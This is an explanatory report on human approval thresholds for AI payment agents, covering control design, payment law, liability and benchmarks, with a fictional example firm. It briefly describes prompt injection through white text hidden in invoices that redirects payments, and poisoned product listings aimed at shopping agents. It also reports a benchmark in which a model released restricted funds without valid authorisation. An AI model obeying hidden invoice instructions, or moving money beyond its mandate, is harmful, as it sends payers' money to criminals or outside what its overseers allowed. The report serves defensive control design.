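# Human approval thresholds for AI agents that make payments: low-value, high-value and cross-jurisdiction transfers

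## How payment agents work and where human approval fits

A payment agent is software that can plan steps and start payments for a firm or a person. It is built on a language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. In a finance department, the agent reads invoices, compares them with the firm's records, works out what the firm owes and prepares the transfer. With the right credentials, it can also send the money. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, describes adoption as early and still limited, though card networks, technology companies and financial institutions are running trials.

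A firm that uses a payment agent has to decide how much the agent may do without human approval. Having a person approve every payment takes up much of the labour the firm hoped to save, but with no approval at all, a mistaken payment can leave the account before anyone has checked it. Under a threshold scheme, the agent makes small payments by itself, while large payments and payments between jurisdictions wait for a person's approval.

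In this report, an unattended payment is one the agent makes without a person approving it. A sign-off is a named person's approval of a specific payment before the firm sends it. The value limit is the amount above which a single payment needs sign-off. A cross-jurisdiction payment is one where the payer, the payee, their banks or the route fall under more than one country's law.

### One invoice, from arrival to settlement

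The examples throughout use Larkmoor, a fictional laboratory equipment maker with entities in Singapore, Germany and the United States. Its invoices and payment figures are also invented.

Suppose a supplier bills Larkmoor's US entity $6,000 for 48 filter housings at $125 each. The agent starts with reconciliation, which means matching invoices, ledger entries and bank records, and resolving any differences. The usual method for a supplier invoice is a three-way match between the purchase order (what Larkmoor ordered, and at what price), the warehouse receipt (what arrived) and the invoice (what the supplier charges). Here the order and invoice agree, but the warehouse logged only 46 housings.

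Ordinary accounting software would typically flag the mismatch and leave it to a clerk. The agent instead searches the mailbox, finds a message in which the supplier promises the last two housings for next month, and concludes that Larkmoor owes $5,750 today. That is a reasonable reading, but the warehouse may have miscounted, in which case the full $6,000 is due, or the contract may allow Larkmoor to pay nothing until the order is complete. Much of an agent's value lies in settling cases like this one, but a mistake at this stage can lead to a wrong payment.

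Next the agent drafts a proposal with payee, account number, amount, currency and date. A fixed program outside the model checks the proposal against Larkmoor's rules and releases it, refuses it or holds it for sign-off. After release, the bank receives the instruction and passes it to a payment system, which settles it by moving money between the two banks. At some point the payment reaches settlement finality, after which nobody can legally revoke it. According to Davidovic and Tourpe, settlement systems execute an authorised instruction without modifying or reinterpreting it. A mistaken $6,000 payment therefore clears just as a correct $5,750 one does. Afterwards the agent matches the debit on the bank statement with the ledger entry and leaves two housings open on the order.

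A person's power to intervene shrinks along the way.

| Stage | What a person can still do |
|---|---|
| Matching and resolving the difference | Put the invoice on hold, correct the records, call the supplier |
| Proposal | Edit it or reject it |
| Authorisation | Refuse sign-off, if the payment needs one; otherwise only the fixed rules stand in the way |
| Sent, not yet final | Ask the bank to cancel: a transfer dated for tomorrow leaves hours, an instant transfer leaves seconds at most |
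| Final | Ask the payee to return the money, or bring a claim |

Human approval is the last point at which Larkmoor can stop a payment on its own. After that, stopping it depends on the bank. Once the payment is final, Larkmoor can recover the money only if the payee agrees to return it or through a legal remedy.

The 2025 edition of *Federal Internal Control Standards*, which GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, writes for federal managers, distinguishes preventive controls, which avoid an unwanted event before it occurs, from detective controls, which discover and correct it afterwards. Sign-off is a preventive control, while the match against the bank statement is a detective one, whose value depends on how fast someone acts on what it finds. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they generally cost less, and to strengthen and speed up detection in what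 it calls the rare situations where they cannot put a preventive control in place. A firm that uses a threshold scheme deliberately gives up human prevention for most of its payments, so it has to rely more on automated rules before payment and fast checks afterwards than it did when a clerk read every invoice.

### How firms limited their own staff

Spending limits for people long predate AI agents. HM Treasury's *DAO 02/26 letter* (2026) sets out the British government's system of limits for the officials who answer for departmental spending. Each department may spend on its own authority below set thresholds, but needs the Treasury's consent for each proposal above them. The Treasury also lists objective criteria for exceptions and a way to sample specimen cases for examination as common devices.

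A department must ask for approval before any spending that is novel, contentious or repercussive (liable to have effects elsewhere in the public sector), even if the sum is well within its limit. It may not treat silence as consent. It must also count the whole-life cost of a project, which makes it harder to split a large commitment into parts that each fall under the limit. These controls carry over rather well to an agent, which could have a spending limit, a list of payments that need a person's approval whatever their size (such as the first payment to a new supplier), and a sample of its unattended payments for someone to review afterwards.

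The Treasury's limits apply to programmes and contracts, but banks build limits on single transfers into their online portals. Lloyds Bank's *Online payment control* gives the example of an accountant who can make payments of up to £1,000 alone and prepare larger ones for a business partner to approve. A customer can instead require two or three people for every payment. Coutts' *Payment approval* describes separate limits for what a user may approve alone and with a colleague. These settings can also vary by type of payment, so that transfers between a firm's own accounts need one approval and all other payments need two.

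According to Bank of Scotland's *Online payment control*, the bank applies such limits to each payment in a batch, not to the batch total. An accountant with a £1,000 limit could therefore send fifty payments of £900 in one batch, £45,000 in total, without further review.

The portal settings are based on maker-checker, the rule that the person who prepares a payment may not approve it. In Citi's *Why Dual Approval Matters* (2018), the maker creates the request, and the checker, a second person with separate login credentials, examines and releases it. Citi's corporate portal allows up to nine levels of approval, and a firm short of staff can limit the checks to certain types or values of payment. Citi advises having at least three eligible approvers for each transaction so that staff holidays don't delay payments to suppliers. The portal makes a second person compulsory for one class of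 action, changes to a user's permissions, which is sensible because a payment limit would not constrain a user who could raise it alone.

Citi recommends a control in a product it sells, but GAO, an auditor, supports much the same principle. GAO asks managers to consider separating the authority to approve a transaction, the custody of the assets and the accounting for them, and it acknowledges that two people acting together can still defeat this separation.

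### What changes when the maker is a language model

The accountant with the £1,000 limit already works a lot like a payment agent under a threshold scheme. But an agent given only the same login and limit would be a poor substitute for the accountant, because of how language models work and what they read.

A language model generates text by sampling each next piece from a probability distribution, so the same input can produce different outputs. Davidovic and Tourpe note that financial users typically lower the temperature, the setting that controls this variation, but that even a predictable configuration does not guarantee the same result for an individual transaction. Models also hallucinate, generating plausible but incorrect statements. An agent that proposed $5,750 for the filter housings in a test might propose $6,000 next week from the same documents. Clerks are inconsistent too,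 but a firm can only estimate how often the agent errs, and a clean test run does not guarantee that the next payment will be correct.

Speed matters at least as much. An agent that misreads a supplier's new invoice layout can repeat the mistake across every open invoice from that supplier within minutes, while a clerk would repeat it a few times before a colleague noticed. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that the pace of agents' decisions makes it difficult to detect and prevent unauthorised actions before they cause harm, and that an early mistake can grow as later steps build on it. Maker-checker worked partly because makers were slow, and a fast maker can fill the checker's queue with more proposals than anyone can read carefully.

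Payment agents are also exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read. The model may follow them as if they came from its user. IMDA rates an agent with access to untrusted outside data as more exposed than one that reads only an internal knowledge base maintained by trusted staff. A payment agent almost certainly belongs to the more exposed group, because outsiders write the invoices it reads. An attacker could use white text on a white page to direct a payment to a new bank account. Fraudsters deceive people as well, which Citi gives as a reason for dual approval, but a clerk would not see the white text and would probably find the instruction odd if it were visible.

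An agent that both reconciles and pays raises a further problem, which is more about the division of duties than the model. The agent keeps the accounts and starts the payment, and below the value limit nobody else authorises it. GAO wants managers to keep these duties separate. If the agent misreads the warehouse receipt, it may later match the wrong payment against its own wrong ledger entry and find no difference. Adding a second agent as a checker may not fix this if both run on the same model and read the same invoice. Citi claims that dual approval makes staff less tempted to steal because a colleague will look, but this deterrent does not obviously apply to software.

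### Four levels of human involvement

IMDA distinguishes four ways a person can take part in an agent's work in version 1.5 of the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, dated 20 May 2026 and updated on 5 June. Singapore launched the original framework on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026).

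1. Agent proposes, human operates: a person reviews and approves everything the agent does.
2. Agent and human collaborate: the agent needs approval at significant steps, for instance before it makes a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
3. Agent operates, human approves: the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, for instance before it deletes a database or makes a payment above a predefined amount.
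4. Agent operates, human observes: the agent needs no approval while it works, though someone may audit its actions later.

The threshold scheme belongs at the third level, although it treats a $500 transfer as the fourth level would and a $120,000 transfer as the second would. A firm that describes its agent as having "a human in the loop" may therefore have no human involved in most of the agent's payments.

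IMDA's advice on this is not entirely consistent. Elsewhere in the framework, it lists making payments among the irreversible actions that may call for human approval, and gives no minimum amount. Read strictly, that would move every payment up to the second level. But IMDA also regards continuous human oversight of all agent workflows as impractical at scale, and its third level clearly allows for an amount below which nobody approves payments, though it does not name that amount. The guidance may change again. On 7 October 2026, a Singapore minister said that the government was reviewing its frameworks to account for increasingly autonomous agents, as reported in CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

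How much work the third level saves depends on how a firm's payments are spread. Larkmoor makes 10,000 payments a month, and a quarter of those in each band cross a border.

| Size of payment | Payments a month | Average | Total value | Share of value | Crossing a border |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $2,000 | 9,000 | $500 | $4.5 million | 13.5% | 2,250 |
| $2,000 to $12,500 | 800 | $6,000 | $4.8 million | 14.4% | 200 |
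| Above $12,500 | 200 | $120,000 | $24.0 million | 72.1% | 50 |
| All | 10,000 | $3,330 | $33.3 million | 100% | 2,500 |

At the second level, Larkmoor's staff would sign off 10,000 payments a month. With a value limit of $12,500, they would sign off 200, which is 2% of the payments and about 72% of the money. The filter housings would be paid for without sign-off. Lowering the limit to $2,000 would require sign-off for them and the rest of the middle band, bringing the total to 1,000 sign-offs a month and about 86% of the money. The share of money covered is only a rough guide to losses avoided, because small payments may go wrong more often than large ones or be harder to recover.

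Requiring approval for every cross-border payment changes the workload far more than the choice between those two limits. With a $12,500 limit, it raises the number of sign-offs from 200 to 2,650. If cross-border payments in each band have the same average value as the rest, the extra 2,450 sign-offs raise the share of money under review from 72% to 79%, and 2,250 of them are for payments of about $500 each.

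## What payment law says about amounts, authentication and liability

Payment law in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States sets no amount above which a company must have a person approve its payments. Larkmoor can choose a limit of $12,500 or $2,000, or no limit. The law does determine when a bank must check that an instruction comes from its customer, and who loses the money if a payment is wrong. A value limit that exists only in Larkmoor's own software has little effect on either.

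Nearly all of these rules treat consumers and companies differently. Banks mostly cannot contract out of their duties to consumers. A company has less protection by default and can agree to waive part of it, often in return for a channel through which its software can send bulk payments. Rules that protect a person using an AI shopping assistant may therefore not cover Larkmoor.

### Strong customer authentication

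In the EU and the UK, a bank must apply strong customer authentication when a customer starts an electronic payment, unless an exemption applies. This means verifying the payer with at least two independent factors of different kinds: something the payer knows (a password), has (a phone) or is (a fingerprint). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* sets out the detailed standards, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

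Remote payments also require dynamic linking. The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code works only for that amount and payee. If a manager at Larkmoor's German entity authenticates a transfer of €5,750 to the filter supplier, and the agent then changes the amount to €6,000 or substitutes another payee, the code becomes invalid. For a batch, the code covers the total amount and the specified payees, so a manager who authenticates fifty invoices together may see a single sum.

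This authentication is close to a sign-off, since a known person has seen the amount and the payee before the money is sent. But it only shows who agreed to the payment. A manager who authenticates an overpriced €6,000 order for 46 filter housings has still fully complied with the law.

An agent cannot ordinarily complete this procedure by itself, because it has no fingerprint and should not hold the manager's phone. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, says that no current UK or EU rules explicitly provide for authentication started by a non-human. It suggests tokens, limited in time and scope, that attest to a person's earlier authentication. *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, expects regulators to consider something similar and regards the existing exemptions as only a limited alternative.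 The exemptions do seem limited for consumers, but companies have more leeway.

### Exemptions an agent can use

An exemption allows a bank to skip strong customer authentication but does not require it to. Larkmoor would have to ask its bank which exemptions it applies.

The low-value exemption covers remote payments of up to €30. The bank must also check that earlier payments since the payer last authenticated either total no more than €100 or number no more than five. A consumer's agent could buy a €12 subscription under this exemption. Larkmoor's smallest payments average $500, so the exemption is nearly useless to it.

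The exemption for trusted beneficiaries is more promising. A customer can keep a list of payees at its bank and must authenticate to create or change it. The bank may then let payments to those payees through without further authentication, whatever the amount. If Larkmoor's German entity lists the filter supplier, its agent could in principle pay that supplier €500 or €50,000 without a person authenticating the payment. A person would still need to authenticate for a new supplier, or for a new account for an existing one. The human check therefore applies to whom the firm pays, which is what invoice fraud usually targets, and leaves the amount to other controls.

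The standards exempt later payments in a series with the same payee and the same amount, which suits rent but not most supplier invoices. They also exempt transfers between accounts that the same person or company holds at the same bank. A transfer from Larkmoor's German entity to its US entity would not qualify, because they are separate legal persons.

The exemption most relevant to Larkmoor is for secure corporate payment processes. It covers companies that start payments through dedicated processes or protocols available only to payers who are not consumers. National authorities must be satisfied that these are at least as secure as the ordinary rules require. The typical case is a direct connection between a company's accounting system and its bank. Again, there is no cap on the amount, and no person needs to see each payment. But the authorities assess the process or protocol, and it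 is less clear how they would treat a language model that decides what goes into an approved channel. A firm that replaces its accounting software with an agent should ask its bank whether the exemption still holds.

### A permitted amount that depends on measured fraud

The remaining exemption, transaction risk analysis, is the nearest thing in payment law to the scheme Larkmoor is trying to design. A bank may skip authentication for a remote payment it considers low-risk, up to an amount that depends on the bank's own fraud rate. The European Commission set these reference rates:

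| Largest payment the bank may exempt | Maximum fraud rate, remote card payments | Maximum fraud rate, remote credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |

The fraud rate is the value of unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, over a rolling 90 days. The bank must count fraud even if it later recovers the money, and must include both authenticated and exempt payments.

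A bank that handles €2 billion of remote credit transfers in a quarter and finds €150,000 of fraud has a fraud rate of 0.0075%. This is low enough to exempt payments of up to €250, but not €500. If the bank cuts fraud to €100,000, the rate falls to 0.005% and it may exempt payments of up to €500. If fraud instead rises to €250,000, the rate is 0.0125%, and the bank must immediately report this to its authority, along with its planned response. After two consecutive quarters above 0.01%, its limit drops from €250 to €100. It can regain the €250 limit after one quarter at or below 0.01%, provided it notifies the authority and supplies evidence.

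For credit transfers, the lower the fraud rate, the higher the cap, roughly in proportion. If fraud were spread evenly over the money, the expected fraud on the largest exempt payment (the cap multiplied by its fraud rate) would be 2.5 cents at €500, 2.5 cents at €250 and 1.5 cents at €100. The corresponding card figures are 5, 15 and 13 cents, so this pattern is probably not the principle behind the table. Still, a bank that halves its fraud rate to move from the €250 row to the €500 row may exempt credit transfers twice as large.

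As well as having a low fraud rate, the bank must score each payment in real time. It cannot use the exemption if it finds, for example, abnormal spending, signs of malware or a payee in a high-risk location. Legitimate payments by agents may score badly. Freshfields notes that many fraud systems raise alerts when payment requests arrive in quick succession, as they do when an agent works through invoices. The bank must have its method and reported fraud rates audited at least once a year, with an external auditor in the first year and at least every three years after that.

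Larkmoor cannot simply adopt this table. The fraud rate is calculated across all of the bank's customers, so a careful firm can't earn a higher cap for itself. The rate also excludes errors that aren't fraud, such as an agent paying a genuine invoice twice. But the same mechanism would work well for agents: a defined error measure, a permitted amount for each level, a rule for losing the higher amount, and an outsider who checks the numbers. A firm would need to replace the fraud rate with a measure of how often its agent is wrong.

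India uses fixed amounts to determine when a recurring payment needs extra authentication. A June 2022 Reserve Bank of India circular allows recurring payments of up to ₹15,000 each by card, prepaid wallet or UPI, the country's instant payment system, without an additional factor of authentication once the customer has authenticated the mandate and the first payment. In December 2023 the Reserve Bank raised the amount to ₹100,000 for mutual fund subscriptions, insurance premiums and credit card bills. The customer must receive a notice at least 24 hours before each debit and can opt out. These rules mainly concern consumers with standing mandates and would not cover a one-off supplier payment of $40,000. A firm should check the current figures before relying on them.

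### Reforms under way

The EU's Payment Services Regulation will replace much of the current directive and apply directly in every member state. According to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), the Council adopted its first-reading position on 29 October 2026. The European Parliament's economic committee then backed the regulation by 45 votes to two, with a plenary vote provisionally scheduled for 14 December, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Most of the regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force. If it is published between mid-January and the end of March 2027, the main refund rules would start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029.

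The Council of the European Union's compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps dynamic linking for remote payments and requires strong customer authentication when a payer raises its spending limits through a remote channel. Under that rule, an agent with ordinary access to Larkmoor's account could not raise its own bank-side limit from $12,500 to $50,000 unless someone had also given it the authentication factors.

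Another change that could help companies is that the European Banking Authority, which will write the new exemptions, may base them partly on whether the payer is a consumer. It could therefore create an exemption for corporate agents without loosening the rules for households, although the text does not require it to.

The compromise text also provides for recurring credit transfers whose amounts can vary. The payer authenticates once, when it agrees to the frequency, the amounts and the circumstances in which the amounts may change, and does not have to act on later payments. This is very close to a mandate for an agent, but the payee must request each transfer and the payer's bank must start it, so the provision does not fit an agent that decides when to pay on Larkmoor's behalf.

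The UK government has already committed to revoking the authentication provisions in its payment regulations so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can write rules based more on outcomes. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published on 14 July, acknowledges that the existing regulations predate AI and may not fully support agents. It asks whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating, but proposes no answer. Firms had until 6 October to respond (Linklaters, 2026). In March, the FCA had said it would consider whether agentic payments require new or changed regulation, which Payment Expert (2026) called a notable step beyond its usual practice of applying existing frameworks to new technology.

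A firm that builds a payment agent in 2026 should therefore make the European amounts and authentication steps easy to change. The distinction between authorised and unauthorised payments is likely to last longer, and most of what follows depends on it.

### An agent pays $40,000 on a $12,500 mandate

Suppose a supplier bills Larkmoor $4,000.00 and the agent reads it as $40,000. Larkmoor's mandate lets the agent pay up to $12,500 alone, but somebody has misconfigured the program that should hold larger payments. The bank receives an instruction with valid credentials and executes it. The supplier then becomes insolvent and cannot return the extra $36,000.

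The table shows who would probably bear the loss under each regime, first if the limit existed only in Larkmoor's own records, and then if the bank had agreed to enforce it. The consumer rows cover a private customer whose agent makes the same mistake, which is less realistic because few people let software pay $40,000 bills.

| Payer and regime | Bank did not know of the limit | Bank had agreed to enforce the limit |
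|---|---|---|
| Company, US (Article 4A) | Company | Bank |
| Consumer, US (Regulation E) | Consumer | Bank, if the limit was part of its security procedures |
| Company, EU or UK | Company, in most cases | Probably the bank, subject to the contract |
| Consumer, EU or UK | Depends on whether a person authenticated $40,000 | Probably the bank |

**United States, company.** Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs commercial payment orders and all wire transfers, and every state has adopted it in nearly the same form. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, a bank and its customer may agree in advance on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order generally binds the customer even if the customer didn't authorise it. Larkmoor's bank checked the credentials as agreed, so Larkmoor loses the $36,000.

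Under section 4A-202, to hold the customer to an unauthorised order, the bank must also have complied with any written agreement or instruction that restricts which orders it may accept in the customer's name. If Larkmoor and the bank had agreed in writing that the agent's credentials were valid for at most $12,500, the bank could not rely on the security procedure to enforce a $40,000 order. Telling the relationship manager about the limit orally would not be enough. Even a written instruction fails if it conflicts with the parties' written agreement or arrives too late for the bank to act on it.

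Larkmoor might also argue that the procedure was not commercially reasonable. A court would consider what the customer had told the bank it wanted, the usual size and frequency of its payments, the alternative procedures the bank offered, and the procedures that similar banks and customers use. A $40,000 payment would not look unusual for a firm that makes 200 payments a month averaging $120,000.

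A firm that turns off dual approval at its bank so that an agent can make payments may have to bear the loss if a payment is fraudulent. If the bank offered a reasonable security procedure, and the customer refused it and agreed in writing to be bound by payment orders made under a weaker one, Article 4A treats the weaker procedure as reasonable. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), a US appeals court left a company with the loss from a fraudulent $440,000 wire partly because the company had declined the bank's dual-control option. Larkmoor should keep dual approval at the bank for payments above its limit, even if its own software already holds those payments for approval.

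Larkmoor probably could not avoid liability under Section 4A-203 either. That section protects a customer who can prove that an unauthorised order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who gained access through a source it controlled. Courts would have to decide how those words apply to software, but they are unlikely to treat an agent that Larkmoor installed, running on its own systems with its own credentials, as an outside intruder.

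**United States, consumer.** Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, so it does not help Larkmoor, and it isn't much help to the consumer here either. According to the Mondaq note, the law presumes a transfer was authorised if the consumer gave credentials to an agent, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended, unless the bank had been notified that the consumer had revoked the authority or the bank had breached its own security procedures. Telling the bank "my agent may spend up to $12,500" is not obviously a revocation, so a consumer who wants the limit to count needs the bank to build it into its controls.

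Credit cards give consumers more room to dispute a payment. Under Regulation Z, a consumer can dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that was not delivered as agreed. In practice, the merchant then bears the loss rather than the card issuer. This protection has little relevance to an overpaid supplier invoice.

**European Union and United Kingdom, company.** The current EU directive, which UK law also implemented, treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank. Larkmoor's contract probably provides that an instruction sent through the corporate channel with valid credentials counts as consent. If so, the $40,000 payment was authorised, whatever Larkmoor's internal mandate allowed, and the bank owes nothing. If the contract limits those credentials to $12,500 per payment, a larger payment lacks the agreed consent, so Larkmoor would have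 a good claim that the $40,000 payment was unauthorised. Banks generally have to refund unauthorised payments.

Larkmoor's claim to a refund is weaker than a consumer's, because the directive lets a bank and a corporate customer agree to drop several of the liability rules, including the bank's burden of proving that a payment was authorised. Larkmoor's lawyers should check the contract for such terms before anyone relies on a refund.

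The new EU regulation may add another way to hold the bank liable. Under the compromise text, the payer's bank must monitor a transaction before executing it. If it fails to do so and the payer suffers financial damage, the bank is liable, and it must prove that it complied. The provision protects the "payer", which appears to include companies. But the monitoring is for fraud, so a bank that properly screened a payment to a genuine supplier and let it through would have complied.

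**European Union and United Kingdom, consumer.** A $40,000 transfer is far above every amount-based exemption from authentication. Unless the payee was on the trusted list or another exemption applied, dynamic linking required the bank to have the consumer authenticate that exact amount. Either the consumer did so, which means a person approved the transfer, or the bank skipped a required step. If the consumer had given the agent the phone and the password, the bank would argue that the consumer was grossly negligent, and it is hard to predict how a court would decide.

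Corporate channels remove this protection because they let companies send payments without a person seeing each amount. This makes them convenient for an agent, but it also means no one at Larkmoor would have noticed the extra zero.

Pinsent Masons argues that the law will have to divide authorisation into two stages. If a consumer gives an agent £100 a month to spend, the first stage is the grant of that budget and the second is whether each payment stays within it. The firm that deploys the agent may have to take some responsibility for the second stage. On this approach, the $40,000 payment fails at the second stage, and the dispute moves from the bank to whoever supplied the agent. Freshfields also treats liability for an agent that exceeds a customer's limit as an open question, on which regulators have given no guidance.

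Larkmoor may already have a claim against its software supplier under their contract. The Mondaq note calls this the real area of legal risk in agentic payments, because the statutes do not resolve it and the outcome depends on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. In its example, an agent books a connecting flight with an hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The booking meets every instruction, but no sensible traveller would want it. A dispute over an amount limit is much simpler. If the mandate's limit is $12,500 and the log records a payment of $40,000, Larkmoor needs only to establish whose component failed, and in this case it may well have been Larkmoor's own configuration.

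### Reimbursement for authorised push payment fraud

In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Because the victim authorises the payment, the ordinary refund for unauthorised payments does not apply, but the UK has required reimbursement since October 2024. According to Freshfields, the sending bank must reimburse the consumer in most cases, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, up to £85,000. The scheme also covers very small businesses and charities, but a firm that pays out more than $30 million a month is far too large to qualify.

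The scheme would not cover the $40,000 overpayment even if Larkmoor were a consumer, because nobody committed fraud. It is unclear whether the scheme would apply if a criminal hid instructions in an invoice and a consumer's agent paid the criminal £40,000, because the criminal would have deceived only the software. A person tricked in the same way could expect reimbursement, with each bank paying £20,000.

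Pinsent Masons thinks the scheme will probably need to cover cases where criminals manipulate agents through prompt injection or deceptive product listings. The case for this is fairly strong. The victim is no more to blame than someone who believed a convincing phone call, and was probably less able to spot the trick. The criminal still needs an account to receive the money, and charging half the loss to the bank that provides it gives that bank a reason to check its customers more carefully. If reimbursement depended on whether a human or an agent had read the fraudulent invoice, criminals would also have a strong reason to target agents.

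Limited evidence suggests that the present scheme does not harm fraud prevention. The FCA and the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) counted 126,000 claims between October 2024 and June 2025, about 15% fewer than in the same months a year earlier, and reported that firms were improving their controls. However, this comparison cannot separate the effect of reimbursement from everything else that changed. The PSR commissioned an independent review of its policies on these scams, with a final report due by the third quarter of 2026.

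The main objection is scale. Freshfields warns that payment firms' total exposure could be significant, given how fast and how widely agents can authorise payments. A criminal would need a call centre to deceive 10,000 people by telephone, but one poisoned listing could deceive a shopping agent that all of them use. If each person lost £500, the sending and receiving firms would split a total of £5 million equally, and the £85,000 cap would not reduce it because each claim is far below the cap.

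Banks can also reasonably object that the weakness may lie in an agent they neither built nor chose, and that they may never see the instructions the customer gave it. Pinsent Masons raises the possibility that the developer should bear the loss if the vulnerability was in its software, and Freshfields advises financial institutions to consider sharing the risk with developers by contract. Reimbursing the consumer first and letting the banks recover from the developer would protect the victim without leaving the banks with the whole loss, but only if the developer could pay.

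Extending the scheme to ordinary agent errors is much harder to justify. Reimbursement for fraud pushes banks to detect criminals and close their accounts. If a bank had to refund a payment because an agent misread an invoice, it would be covering an error in someone else's software, and the developer would have less reason to fix it. The EU's rule is narrower even for fraud. Its new refund right protects consumers when a criminal impersonates their own payment provider, but excludes investment, romance and fake police scams, among others, according to The Paypers. A payment triggered by an instruction hidden in a supplier's invoice would not qualify either, unless the criminal posed as the payment provider.

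## Measuring how often a payment agent is wrong

Larkmoor cannot defend a limit of $12,500, or any other amount, until it knows how often its agent is wrong. The error rate, p, is the share of an agent's proposed payments that have the wrong payee, amount or timing, or that are illegal. A wrong proposal counts even if a fixed rule stops it, because p measures the agent rather than the controls around it.

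### Types of error

| Error | Example at Larkmoor | Usual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payee | The $5,750 for filter housings goes to an account named on a forged invoice | Most or all of the payment |
| Wrong amount | The agent pays $6,000 for 46 housings | The difference, unless the supplier credits it |
| Duplicate | The supplier sends a reminder and the agent pays again | Up to the whole second payment, though a regular supplier will often credit it |
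| Wrong time | The agent pays a month early, or after the due date | Interest or a late fee |
| Unlawful payment | The agent pays a company on a sanctions list | Possible penalties, even if the money comes back |
| False match | The agent matches the $5,750 debit with a different order | Nothing at first, but the invoice stays open and the agent may pay it again |

A single error rate for all six would hide most of what Larkmoor needs to know. With a value limit of $12,500 and no other rule, the agent would make 9,800 unattended payments a month, worth $9.3 million. An error rate of 0.5% would mean 49 wrong payments a month, worth about $46,500 in total if they were of average size. If the agent had only made them a month early, Larkmoor would lose about $190 in interest at 5% a year. If it had sent them all to the wrong account and nobody returned the money, Larkmoor would lose the full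 $46,500.

Some errors are also harder to find. Suppliers will complain if they are underpaid but may not report an overpayment. A false match can go unnoticed in the ledger for months if the agent that made it also does the reconciliation. Finding no unlawful payments in a test proves little if hardly any of the payments tested had a connection to a sanctioned party.

A payment that is wrong in two ways should count once in the overall rate and once under each type. Invoices the agent overlooked need a separate count because they have no proposed payment to mark as wrong.

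### A reasoning model as cash manager

Aldasoro and Desai (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 to act as a bank's cash manager, deciding which payments to send now and how much money to keep available. o3 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through intermediate steps before it answers. Their paper, *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, is a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks.

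In the first scenario, the bank had $10 and had two $1 payments waiting, and an urgent $10 payment might arrive in the next period. o3 held back both small payments in all ten runs. It did the same when the researchers reworded the prompt or scaled the amounts up to $1 billion. It also held back every time when the probability of the urgent payment was 0.5%, and in seven of ten runs when it was 0.1%.

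The second scenario added a likely incoming payment. In nine of ten runs, o3 sent a $1 payment and held a $2 one. Aldasoro and Desai consider this suboptimal because it neither kept the full $10 nor fully used the money the bank expected.

In the third, o3 had to choose how much money to set aside at the start of the day, at a cost of 1.5%. The bank owed $5 in the first period and had a 90% chance of owing an urgent $10 in the second. It also had a 99% chance of receiving $5 in each period. o3 set aside $5 in eight of ten runs and more in the others.

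Setting aside $5 is sensible, but the published summary of o3's reasoning understates the risk of having to borrow. It covers only the case where both incoming payments fail, and gives the risk as 0.00045. One missing payment would be enough to leave the bank short of the $10, so the risk is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 0.018, some 40 times higher. The error did no harm here, because setting aside another $5 would still have cost more than it was worth.

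These tests mostly measure whether a model decides consistently, and a model can make the same poor decision ten times out of ten. Whether a bank should delay two payments because of a 0.5% chance of an urgent one depends on the cost of delay, which the first prompt left out. The tests also leave out most of Larkmoor's problem. The researchers typed in every relevant fact, so o3 didn't have to read invoices, verify a payee or match a ledger, and it moved no money. In another test, ChatGPT's agent mode filled in a form with similar questions and tended to ask for a person when it met suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sent $1 million to $5 million. GPT-5 gave similar results to o3 in the main scenarios, but both models are now well behind the best available.

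### Bookkeeping and payments in 2026

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to reconciliation. It gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts from fictional businesses, and asked for journal entries and a balance sheet. No model got the balance sheet exactly right more than 46% of the time. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the scores are mostly of historical interest, but the types of error are still useful to know. In one set of tests, 52% of the entries with the correct account and amount cited the wrong documents, and stronger instructions about citations barely helped. Telling models where their balance sheets disagreed with their own entries improved the balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points, but it made smaller models worse at noticing contradictions between the source documents, so an agent told to fix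 an imbalance may do so by ignoring a real problem in the documents.

Stronger models still struggled in *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), which was published in July and tested them on 160 month-end accounting tasks, 61 of them reconciliations. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria overall and 59.4% on reconciliation. Each model attempted each task eight times, and no model got more than 2.6% of tasks fully correct in all eight attempts. The researchers classified 74 failures by the three best models. Most were errors of reasoning, and none involved a mistake in using the software. Claude Fable 5, for example, treated a programme director's report as written authorisation from a donor and released $15,000 of restricted funds.

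Newer models did better in *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), although the tasks are different, so the scores are not comparable. Four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each made eight attempts at each of 50 tasks in two simulated banks. They completed between 34% and 55% of attempts without a fault, depending on the model and whether the task involved a conversation with a simulated employee. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most consistent, completing all eight attempts without a fault on 13 of the 50 tasks.

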